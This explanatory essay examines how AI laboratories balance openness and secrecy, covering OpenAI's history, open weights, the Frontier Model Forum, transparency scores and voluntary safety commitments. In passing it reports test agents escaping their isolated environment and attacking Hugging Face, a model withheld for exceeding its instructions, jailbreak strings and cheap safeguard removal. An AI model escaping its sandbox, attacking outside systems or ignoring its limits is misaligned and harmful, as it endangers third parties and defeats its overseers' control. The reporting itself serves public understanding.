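OpenAI also stopped publishing its method with GPT-4, in March 2023. The model's technical report omitted its size and design, the hardware and computing power used, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI attributed this to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications". Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the bigger reason at that point, though he expected safety to become more important. He also said the company had been wrong to share its research so openly in earlier years.

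The same report included many test scores, and more detail about GPT-4's possible harms than about how OpenAI had built it. Its long account of the risks included examples of dangerous answers that the model gave before OpenAI added safeguards.

In August 2025 OpenAI released the weights of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, the first language models it had released this way since GPT-2. The licence allowed anyone to use, alter and sell them, but OpenAI kept the training data private. Before the release, its staff retrained the larger model to make it as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They reported that even this version stayed below the "high" level of danger in the company's safety framework. Such a test matters more for open weights than for a model offered as a service, because OpenAI cannot recall weights after releasing them.

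### Danger, advantage or cost?

Fear of misuse explains the GPT-2 decision well, because OpenAI named a danger, looked for evidence of it and released the model when it found little. Fear of misuse is a weaker explanation for the decision to withhold GPT-3's weights. By the summer of 2022 anyone could download BLOOM, a somewhat weaker model of about the same size, which an international group of researchers had trained on a French public supercomputer. Within two years several free models were clearly better than GPT-3. Keeping GPT-3's weights secret could no longer prevent much harm, but OpenAI had still not released them when it published gpt-oss.

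Concern about ordinary misuse, such as fraud, also cannot explain why OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4, because a fraudster gains nothing from knowing how many parameters a model has. A rival developer might gain a good deal, and there is a safety argument for keeping such information from rivals too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) that when a leading laboratory publishes its science and code, its rivals catch up. A laboratory that is only slightly ahead can't delay for safety, because it might lose the race. Such openness may therefore make the race closest just before advanced AI arrives, when caution matters most. Bostrom thought the short-term effects of openness were mostly good, and he favoured openness about safety methods and a project's goals. OpenAI made much the same distinction in its Charter, where it planned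 to publish less research but share more safety work.

This argument justifies secrecy only if the leader uses its lead to work on safety. OpenAI's record is mixed. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and tested it for about seven months before release. During those months it also launched ChatGPT, which prompted competitors to rush out their own products, so keeping GPT-4 secret did not give OpenAI a calm period to work in.

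The founders' correspondence shows that they considered making OpenAI less open from the beginning. In January 2016, three weeks after the founding announcement, Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, then co-chair of OpenAI, that the organisation should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He said "Open" meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was fine not to share the science. He still thought sharing everything was right in the short term, and perhaps for longer, because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup". OpenAI published the exchange in March 2024, days after Musk sued it for abandoning its mission.

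The email weakens the claim that OpenAI considered closing only once it had something to sell. It also suggests that the early openness served OpenAI's own interests. Good researchers want to publish, so letting them do so would help a new laboratory compete with Google for staff. This would matter less once OpenAI could offer high pay and the largest models to work on. The founders did not entirely hide their view. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, said the same month that only the mission was immutable and that everything else was a tactic. However, the email became public through a lawsuit in which each side published the messages that helped its case, and one email can't establish what all the founders intended.

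Cost matters mainly because of how it made OpenAI raise money. Donors pledged $1 billion in 2015, and OpenAI expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" of it in the next few years. It received much less than was pledged. Musk gave $38 million in the early years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and OpenAI puts the total from other donors at just over $90 million. By December 2018 Musk was telling his former colleagues that they needed billions of dollars a year.

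OpenAI paid for its expensive training with money from investors who expected a return, which it could earn more easily if rivals did not have its methods. The expense did not in itself require secrecy, since publishing the method behind an expensive model costs little more than publishing the method behind a cheap one. A laboratory with the same costs and a public budget would have had less reason to keep its methods secret.

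Most of OpenAI's decisions after 2019 are consistent with seeking commercial advantage, including its decision to release weights again. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong free model, and soon afterwards Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open releases. By the time OpenAI released gpt-oss, customers who wanted a free model already had good ones, so it lost few sales by offering another. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a stronger model whose weights it did not release.

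OpenAI recently made one disclosure against its immediate commercial interest. In *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November 2026, it said that it had published the progress of its models in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, "despite its competitive sensitivity". It hopes that laboratories will use the measure to agree on levels of capability that a developer must not exceed until it has proved its safeguards. Knowing how far ahead each rival is can make a race more dangerous, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, but laboratories could hardly agree on a capability limit without measuring capability.

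### What could the non-profit still stop?

OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control of the for-profit arm from 2019. In December 2024 the company proposed giving up most of that control. Former employees and charities petitioned the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan, and in May 2025 OpenAI agreed that the non-profit would stay in charge. Fortune (2025) noted that non-profit control set OpenAI apart from Anthropic and xAI, which had also become public benefit corporations, companies that pursue both profit and a stated social purpose.

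OpenAI completed the restructuring that October and removed the cap on investors' profits. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California's attorney general described concessions meant to keep charitable assets for their intended purpose and to prioritize safety. Not For Private Gain counts 20 concessions in the agreements with the two states. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors and can remove them. In decisions about safety and security, these directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can order precautions, up to halting a model's release.

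These powers look strong on paper, and some evidence suggests that the committee has used them. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified in the spring of 2026 that it had twice formally requested a delay to a model, and that its requests for information had caused other delays. He said that nobody at the company had pushed back. But OpenAI has not disclosed which models the committee delayed, when or why, so outsiders can't judge whether the delays prevented anything serious.

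In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI staff had noticed agents exchanging messages as early as May, and in late June had linked suspicious activity to the test. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone told the committee about these signs. OpenAI says the committee oversees its investigation of the attack. In September, the company decided not to release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not reliably stay within the limits of its instructions. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* attributed the decision to the company and did not mention the committee.

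The committee's independence is also in doubt. Its members are part-time directors, and *Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano then joined the foundation's board but not the company's, about six weeks before the deadline for such an appointment in the agreement with California. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy page that gives the company poor marks, he and Kolter are two of the foundation's 11 directors. The other nine are supposed to put the mission first as directors of the foundation, but they also sit on the board of the company, which needs to satisfy investors.

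In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring. It also names as a defendant the foundation, which the state had relied on to supervise OpenAI. No court has tested the allegations. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI had already called the attack a "warning shot" and pledged more isolated test environments and stronger controls. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was admitting four outside organisations to examine its models and safeguards. Neither the 2015 announcement nor the Charter mentioned this kind of openness.

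### Who can enforce a founding promise?

Musk's lawsuit did not settle whether OpenAI owed the public anything because of how it began. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. A Chinese legal commentary, Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, explains that under the verdict form, jurors had to stop once they found that a claim was filed too late, so they never decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, the legal duty to use donated assets for their stated purpose. Musk's side said it intended to appeal, and his separate claims about competition continue.

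The verdict is therefore not evidence that OpenAI kept or broke its promises. Even a ruling on the merits might have revealed little about openness, because a charity can change its methods without abandoning its mission, and OpenAI would have argued that publishing was only ever a method. Texas has since sued OpenAI under consumer law. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Sued By Texas Attorney General Over Deceptive Practices* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of leaving its non-profit mission for rapid commercial growth, but the suit is mainly about harm to ChatGPT users.

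OpenAI wrote its own promise of openness and could revise it without anyone else's agreement. Its Charter already allowed it to publish less. Researchers and journalists criticised each step away from openness, which is how a research norm is supposed to work, but the criticism did not stop customers from buying or investors from investing. A laboratory can follow such a norm sincerely for years and then drop it when keeping it becomes expensive.

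The concessions of 2025 are different because public officials are parties to them and can go to court. They protect the foundation's control and its authority over safety, but do little to promote the sharing of research. Among the concessions that Not For Private Gain describes, the main duty to publish is a requirement to report each year on progress towards the mission. The company must also adopt the Charter, which may give some legal weight to the words "public goods", but the Charter lets OpenAI decide how much research that means.

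OpenAI's history alone can't show that every private laboratory would go the same way. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary for-profit company, and Anthropic, a public benefit corporation with a trust meant to protect its mission. It concludes that all three resolve conflicts between mission and money in favour of money, which makes it less likely that OpenAI's particular structure caused the change. But all three are American companies that need vast amounts of capital, so the comparison can't separate the effect of private ownership from that of needing so much capital. DeepSeek is also private, and it gave away the weights of its best model.

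The case also cannot show what would have happened if OpenAI had remained a small non-profit. It might have published everything and fallen so far behind that few people needed its research. OpenAI argued in its Charter that it had to be at the cutting edge to influence how AI affects society, and that work on safety and policy alone would not be enough.

A public laboratory would not have published everything either. If its model could have helped someone design a pathogen, it would have had to keep the weights secret, as government weapons laboratories do with their designs. It would have had less reason to withhold the ordinary scientific details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-4 report, unless the governments funding it were racing one another too.

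## What do laboratories share today, and what do they keep?

OpenAI's mix of openness and secrecy is common in the industry. The leading American laboratories all publish some safety research and give away some software, but they sell access to their models and mostly keep the models' design and training data private. People who depend on the free research or software need to know whether the company can withdraw it and whether it has a lasting reason to keep providing it.

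| What companies share | Recent examples | Who can use it | Who can withdraw it | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety research | Anthropic's "constitution" for its Claude models, 2026 | Anyone | Nobody, though the company can stop publishing | Reputation, recruits, outside criticism |
| Testing and interpretability tools | Petri and Gemma Scope 2, both 2025 | Anyone with the skills and a computing budget | Nobody, though the company can stop maintaining them | Outsiders find faults at their own expense |
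| Open weights | DeepSeek-R1, 2025; Meta's Muse Glimmer, 2026 | Anyone with enough chips, within the licence | Nobody in practice | Users, free improvements, pressure on rivals' prices |
| Technical standards | Model Context Protocol; C2PA | Anyone | The body that controls later versions can change them | Products that work with other companies' products |
| Threat reports | The Frontier Model Forum's exchange | Members | The members | Early warning of attacks |
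| Research grants | The AI Safety Fund | Applicants whom the fund selects | The donors, once existing grants end | Useful research and goodwill |

### Research, tools and standards

Rival laboratories share some of their safety work. In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and elsewhere published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which urges developers to keep a model's intermediate reasoning readable because it can reveal that the model is about to misbehave. The next month, OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of running their own safety tests on each other's models. In January 2026, Anthropic published the constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave, and waived its copyright so that anyone, including competitors, can copy the text.

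Laboratories mostly keep their models' reasoning traces private. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* explains that another developer could train a model on these traces and reproduce dangerous abilities without the safeguards. It also mentions intellectual property. Hiding the traces protects against both misuse and imitation, so outsiders can't tell how much each reason counts. Hiding them also deprives independent researchers of the material that the 2025 paper recommended monitoring.

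Anthropic's Petri, a free program released in October 2025, tests AI models for bad behaviour. A user describes a situation, one model talks with the model being tested, and another model scores the transcripts. Petri depends on free software from Britain's AI Security Institute, a public body. Anyone can get the program, but a researcher who wants to test a closed model with it has to pay for each conversation and can lose their account.

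Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope 2, from December 2025, breaks down the internal activity of Google's Gemma 3 models into small patterns that people can try to interpret. The company says it stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, far more than most universities could afford. Barrett would class it as a single best effort, where one rich supplier is enough. But it works only on Gemma models, which are weaker than the Gemini models that Google sells. Only people with access to Gemini's weights can check whether the same patterns appear there.

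Companies clearly benefit from sharing technical standards. Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol in November 2024 as a common way for AI applications to connect to other software, such as calendars and databases. Connecting ten applications to 20 tools could need 200 connectors, one for each pair, but with a shared protocol each application and tool has to support it only once, for a total of 30 implementations. OpenAI and Google adopted the protocol in 2025, and that December Anthropic handed it to a new foundation within the non-profit Linux Foundation. Anthropic gave up sole control, but it still benefits because a tool built for ChatGPT can now also work with Claude.

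C2PA is both a standard for recording where an image, video or sound file came from and the coalition that maintains it. Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded the coalition in 2021, and Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024. A camera or image generator attaches a signed record to each file, and anyone can check whether somebody has altered the record. Google built the standard into the camera of its Pixel 10 phone in 2025. The standard gives the companies a shared way to respond to complaints about fakes and to laws that require labels. However, a screenshot removes the record, and a forger can choose a generator that never adds one, so the standard mainly helps honest publishers prove where their pictures came from.

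### The case for and against open weights

Chinese companies supply many of the strongest free models. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it. Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu also release weights. The phone maker Xiaomi did the same in September 2026, according to TechNode's *Xiaomi open-sources MiMo-V2.6 models after scaling reinforcement learning* (2026). Free weights can attract foreign users who would hesitate to send their data to a Chinese server, and Alibaba can also sell them computing time. But these companies choose what to release, and Alibaba kept the weights of Qwen3-Max, its largest model of 2025, private.

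Meta has changed its approach to releasing models more than once. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called open source "the path forward" for AI and said Meta could afford it because selling access to models was not its business. A year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. In April 2026 the company launched Muse Spark without publishing the weights, and in August it released Muse Glimmer with them. In October it launched another family of models, which it said could compete at the frontier (Fried, 2026, *Meta unveils new frontier-class AI models to compete with OpenAI, Anthropic*). People who downloaded Meta's older Llama models can keep running them, but those releases do not oblige Meta to give away anything else.

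One argument for open weights is that they let more people study AI models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of characters that made those models answer harmful requests, and some of the strings also worked on ChatGPT and other closed systems. Research on open-weight models can therefore sometimes expose faults in models that outsiders can't examine directly.

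Open weights can also make power less concentrated. A hospital or government that runs a model on its own computers does not depend on a foreign company's prices, rules or survival. Free models limit what closed laboratories can charge and give new companies something to build on. This effect is limited because few of the organisations that can use a released model could afford to train one.

The main argument against releasing a model's weights is that the developer cannot recall them or stop people from removing the model's safeguards. In *BadLlama* (2023), Gade and colleagues removed the safeguards from a version of Meta's Llama 2 for less than $200.

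Better safeguards may be possible. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues left text about dangerous biology out of the training data, then tried to teach it to the models afterwards. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such text. However, they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. They also had only 6.9 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well for a frontier model.

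Supporters and critics often disagree about how much one more release adds to what people can already get. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI compared it with existing free models and concluded that it would add little danger in biology. That test is reasonable for a single model, but each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If each developer adds a little danger, free models could become very dangerous even though no single release added much.

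Because a mistaken release cannot be undone, it makes sense to release models well below the frontier more freely than models with new and poorly understood abilities.

### What the Frontier Model Forum publishes and what only members see

The Frontier Model Forum is the main body through which American laboratories share safety information with one another. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in July 2023, and it announced in May 2024 that Amazon and Meta were joining. Those six are still the only members. Neither Elon Musk's xAI nor any Chinese laboratory belongs.

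To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, according to the Forum's *Membership* page. It must also publish guidelines for assessing the models' risks, have safety reviews that may delay a release, support outside research and help fund the Forum for at least three years. These conditions keep out companies that would use what members share without contributing. They may also exclude the developers that most need advice, since a company that denies the risks of its models cannot join.

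The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists six board members, each from a different company and most of them in policy or public affairs. The Forum is small compared with its members, with operating revenue of $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Thomas (2026) points out in *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* that the Forum lacks legal authority, compulsory membership and government oversight.

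In March 2025 all six companies signed an agreement to share information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The voluntary agreement covers weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (methods of getting around a model's safeguards), and threats, such as attempts to break into a model or tamper with it. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page adds "capabilities of concern", such as an ability to help with biological weapons or to act without human control.

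The Frontier Model Forum publishes its general advice. By the end of July 2026, its *Publications* page listed 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on topics such as biosafety thresholds, third-party assessments and the security of AI agents. Later that year, the Forum released *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which sets out a draft method for judging how serious a jailbreak is, and invited public comments until 21 December.

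Members receive more specific material. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 mentions collections of jailbreaks, reports of security flaws and improved safety procedures. The companies have also used the exchange to develop test data and guidance on requests that could serve either legitimate research or an attack. The Forum considers some of these resources too sensitive to publish. It does not say how many reports members have exchanged or give an example of an attack the exchange prevented, so outsiders cannot judge how well it works.

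Members have good reason to keep these reports secret, since a public collection of working jailbreaks would help attackers. Sharing them within the group also benefits outsiders, because a flaw that Google reports and Anthropic repairs no longer endangers Anthropic's customers or the people they might have harmed. Developers outside the Forum still do not receive the reports, though the Forum plans to try sharing with non-members, starting with other frontier companies. In 2025 it also proposed making some biosafety test results public, sharing others with trusted experts and keeping the rest private.

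Governments depend on the companies' goodwill too. In a brief, the Frontier Model Forum (2026) describes how a developer might tell an agency about a new ability or early test results. It says the exchange may be informal, with both sides agreeing on what is useful to share. That leaves a company free to withhold a finding.

Competition law can also discourage sharing among companies, because it restricts what rivals may agree with one another. In *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, Schnabel and Crane (2026) support a bill to make clear that legitimate work on AI security is allowed. The Forum's own exchange has continued without the bill, under legal arrangements meant to comply with competition law. Some members want a body with a larger role. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) reported that the three companies were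 planning one modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers.

### Who pays outside researchers?

The Forum's founding members and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund in October 2023 to support research outside the companies. The annual report gives the fund's size as $12 million, while the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page puts it at "$10 million+". Either sum is a few per cent of the cost of building one leading model, and the companies contributed only part of it.

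The fund awarded $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 in its second, in November 2025. One grant paid for the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that measure whether a model can help with practical problems in virus research. Company safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can get the questions. Another grant supported about 1,000 test prompts on bacterial threats, which were awaiting a review of whether publishing them would be dangerous. The grants provide better tests of the companies' models, both for the companies and for people who want to check their claims.

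A separate organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. The Forum took over after Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, so a body the companies control now manages grants for research into their products. Researchers who hope for another grant may hesitate to choose a project that would embarrass the donors, although the Forum's role does not show that the grants are biased.

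Companies can reduce that problem by giving money to a fund that somebody else runs. According to *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026), OpenAI committed $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, which Britain's AI Security Institute leads, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. OpenAI's commitment alone is more than half the size of the AI Safety Fund. Laboratories also give researchers free credits to use their models. These credits cost the company less than their listed price, and it can withdraw them at any time.

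### How much do companies disclose?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, by researchers from Stanford, Princeton and other universities, is an attempt to measure how much companies withhold, which a list of what they give away can't show. It checks whether companies disclose 100 specific pieces of information about the resources that went into a model, the model itself and how people use it after release.

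| Edition | Companies scored | Source of the information | Indicators | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public information that the researchers collected | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports that the companies submitted | Same 100 | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies; the researchers collected the rest | 9 unchanged, 36 adapted, 55 new | 41 | 95 |

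*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) established the method. In 2024 the researchers asked companies to report on themselves, and each company published new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Much of that year's rise in scores therefore came from the request itself, which showed that companies could easily give up some of their earlier secrecy.

The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, conclude that transparency got worse, but they had also made the test stricter. A company could no longer earn a point by describing its model's abilities in terms as vague as "text generation". The set of companies also changed, with four low-scoring newcomers: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), xAI (14) and Midjourney (14). The average for the other nine works out at about 49.

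Other evidence suggests that part of the decline was real. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, down from 74% the year before, and this drop has nothing to do with harder indicators. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. Scores fell by 14 points at OpenAI, 29 at Meta and 37 at Mistral, but rose at IBM and Writer. Of the six companies in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the top two scores in 2023 and the bottom two in 2025.

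Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used, and how their models are used and what effects they have. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others scored zero for basic information about the model, such as its size and design. Most companies published test results, but none adequately disclosed how much the test questions overlapped with the training data. Without that information, a reader cannot tell whether a model solved a problem or reproduced an answer from its training data.

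All five Forum members in the 2025 edition of the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid an embarrassing score but have little reason to aim for a high one. The three most transparent companies, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, sell mainly to businesses, and may disclose more because those customers demand more information before they buy. The index measures disclosure, not safety, so IBM's score of 95 does not mean that its models are safer than Anthropic's.

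Releasing model weights doesn't guarantee broader disclosure either. The five companies that release weights scored higher on average than the eight that do not, but DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30.

### Which safety topics do company researchers neglect?

For *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) searched the websites of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI and a large online archive of research papers. They found 80 papers that the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on making AI less likely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse, and assigned each to the topic it fitted best.

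| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving how models learn from human feedback | 31 |
| Interpreting a model's internal workings | 19 |
| Making models reliable in unusual situations | 10 |
| Testing for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Designing systems that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous knowledge | 2 |
| Building deliberately misaligned models to study | 1 |
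| Risks from several AI systems interacting | 0 |
| Controlling models that may be working against their developer | 0 |

The two largest topics account for 50 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues attribute this concentration partly to commercial incentives. Training a model on human feedback began as a safety technique, but it also makes a chatbot more helpful and less likely to offend a customer. The researchers also considered reputation and regulation, and identified three topics that laboratories would probably continue to neglect under all these incentives: safe design, interactions between AI systems and the study of deliberately misaligned models.

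One of those predictions soon looked too pessimistic. Anthropic published prominent work on misaligned models in the following year, including a March 2025 study in which it trained a model to have a hidden goal and then challenged teams to discover it. The study that made the predictions deliberately left out the values of staff and leaders, so researchers' own interests may have mattered more than it allowed. Counting papers also misses secret research and blog posts, and it treats minor and important papers alike. The companies may have worked on controlling untrustworthy models before 2024 without publishing anything about it.

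*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, compared research from five companies and six American universities. It identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. Company research increasingly concentrated on training and testing models before release, and paid less attention to bias and other problems that appear once people use the models. The study also found large gaps in coverage of medicine, finance, misinformation, copyright, and features that persuade users or make a product addictive.

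University researchers can't easily fill these gaps, because they lack data as well as money, and more grants would only help with the money. To study whether a chatbot makes people dependent on it, for example, they need to know how people use it, but the Transparency Index found that usage is among the subjects companies are most secretive about. Strauss and colleagues recommend giving outside researchers access to such data.

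### AlphaFold's public foundations

The AlphaFold database is probably the best evidence that a private laboratory can supply a global public good. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which helps determine what the protein does. Finding that shape by experiment can take months or years. In 2020, DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) entered its AI system AlphaFold 2 in CASP, a regular contest to predict unpublished protein structures. The system predicted many of them about as accurately as experiments could.

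DeepMind published AlphaFold's method and code in July 2021 and opened a database with about 350,000 predicted protein structures. A year later the database held more than 200 million, covering nearly every protein scientists had catalogued. Anyone, including a drug company, can download them under a licence that requires only credit.

The European Bioinformatics Institute, near Cambridge, hosts the database. The institute is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory, which its member states created and fund. If DeepMind stopped providing new predictions, the institute would still have the existing ones, and the licence would let others copy them. Meta, by contrast, hosted its own collection of more than 600 million predicted structures, which it published in 2022. It disbanded the team behind the collection in 2023, and researchers wondered how long the company would keep paying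 to host it.

Public institutions also supplied most of AlphaFold's training data. It trained mainly on about 170,000 structures from the Protein Data Bank, a free archive that dates from 1971. Scientists worked out those structures by experiment, often with public money, and journals came to require authors to deposit their results. The archive's American operators estimate that replacing one structure would cost about $100,000, which puts the total for all 170,000 at around $17 billion. AlphaFold also compares related proteins from public databases, because parts of a protein that tend to change together across species are probably close to each other in the folded shape.

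DeepMind still made a large contribution. It combined this material with new methods and great computing power, and produced good predictions before the universities did. A team led by David Baker at the University of Washington came close to matching it with a free system in 2021, so scientists would probably have had good predictions without DeepMind, but perhaps years later and for fewer proteins. Two DeepMind scientists shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, and its parent company set up Isomorphic Labs to use the technology in drug discovery. The company could still make money after the predictions were given away, because knowing a protein's shape is an early step towards a drug.

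DeepMind shared less of the next version, AlphaFold 3, which was more useful for designing drugs. It described the model in May 2024 without releasing the code, and offered a website that limited the number of predictions and barred commercial use. More than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. In November DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and offered the weights to academics on request. Other groups built less restricted alternatives, including Boltz-2, which researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the company Recursion released in June 2025 for anyone to use, including commercially.

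### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts that an unreleased model had produced, and described the release in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. The Next Web reported in *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) that the manuscripts include a claimed proof of one case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each step. OpenAI warned that results without Lean proofs could contain errors.

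A correct proof is close to a pure public good. Mathematicians can read it, teach it and build on it without OpenAI's permission, and the company cannot take it back. They can also check a Lean proof without the model, although someone still has to confirm that the statement proved in Lean is the one the manuscript claims. Mathematicians will have to check the manuscripts without a Lean proof themselves, which could take a great deal of unpaid work. AlphaFold's users had more help, because a public contest had tested the system and each prediction comes with an estimate of its reliability.

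DeepMind also released AlphaFold 2 itself, so biologists can run it on newly discovered proteins. Mathematicians can't put new questions to the model behind the 722 manuscripts, because OpenAI has withheld it. OpenAI may have good safety reasons, since a model this capable in mathematics could also be good at finding flaws in software. But while it withholds the model, OpenAI decides which problems the model works on, and everyone else can study only the answers it publishes.

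## Have companies kept their voluntary safety commitments?

A laboratory may give up much more by keeping a safety commitment than by giving away a proof or a testing tool, because it may have to delay a launch or withhold a finished model. Since 2023 the leading companies have made several such commitments to governments. They have done much of what they promised about testing and reporting, though outsiders often can't check the details, and some have loosened the promises most likely to restrict them.

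### The White House and Seoul lists

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The signatories promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, to protect their weights from theft, and to earn public trust, for instance by marking AI-generated images. They intended to keep these commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force.

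The July text covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Read strictly, it did not apply to a new model that only matched GPT-4. The September text covered any model more powerful than the signatory's own best. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), criticise much of the wording as vague. For example, one commitment includes "protecting children" without specifying what a company would have to do.

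At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding promises, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their frontier models for potential harms and to set thresholds at which the risks would become "intolerable", as The Logic's *AI safety institutes form network* reported. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. Each company was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The signatories included xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, neither of which had signed the White House list. Four more companies joined later.

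The White House commitments cover what a company should do while it builds and sells models. The Seoul commitments add a condition under which the company should stop. That condition is close to a binding limit in content, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them.

### How 16 companies scored

Wang and colleagues broke the White House list into 30 yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insiders who might steal its weights. They looked for evidence that each of the 16 signatories had met each criterion by the end of 2024, a total of 480 judgements. Two researchers scored each one separately and agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

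The 16 companies scored 53.3% on average. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). These six are the members of the Frontier Model Forum. Among the other ten, IBM scored highest with 53.3%, followed by Nvidia and Salesforce (50% each), Cohere (43%), and Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI and Stability AI (36.7% each). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed a year later than most. The paper lists Adobe at 36.7%, but its group averages are consistent only with a score of 50% for Adobe.

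The Forum's entry conditions already select for some of the behaviour that the study rewards, so its members' lead does not show that joining made them more careful.

| Commitment | Criteria | What the study found |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them, inside and outside the company | 3 | Only OpenAI and Anthropic covered every listed risk |
| Share information on risks | 4 | 53% on average; only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared it with the government |
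| Protect model weights | 3 | 17% on average; 11 companies scored zero |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | 34% on average; eight companies scored zero |
| Mark AI-generated sound and images | 4 | 92% on average |
| Report abilities, limits and safety tests | 7 | All 16 reported abilities |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
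| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company showed that it helped citizens understand AI |

The 92% average for marking is misleading because half of the companies made no audio or image models and got the points automatically. The eight that did make them averaged 84%. The low figure for protecting weights is more worrying, since a thief who copies a model escapes every safeguard its developer put around it. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but the individual scores average 17%.) OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three criteria.

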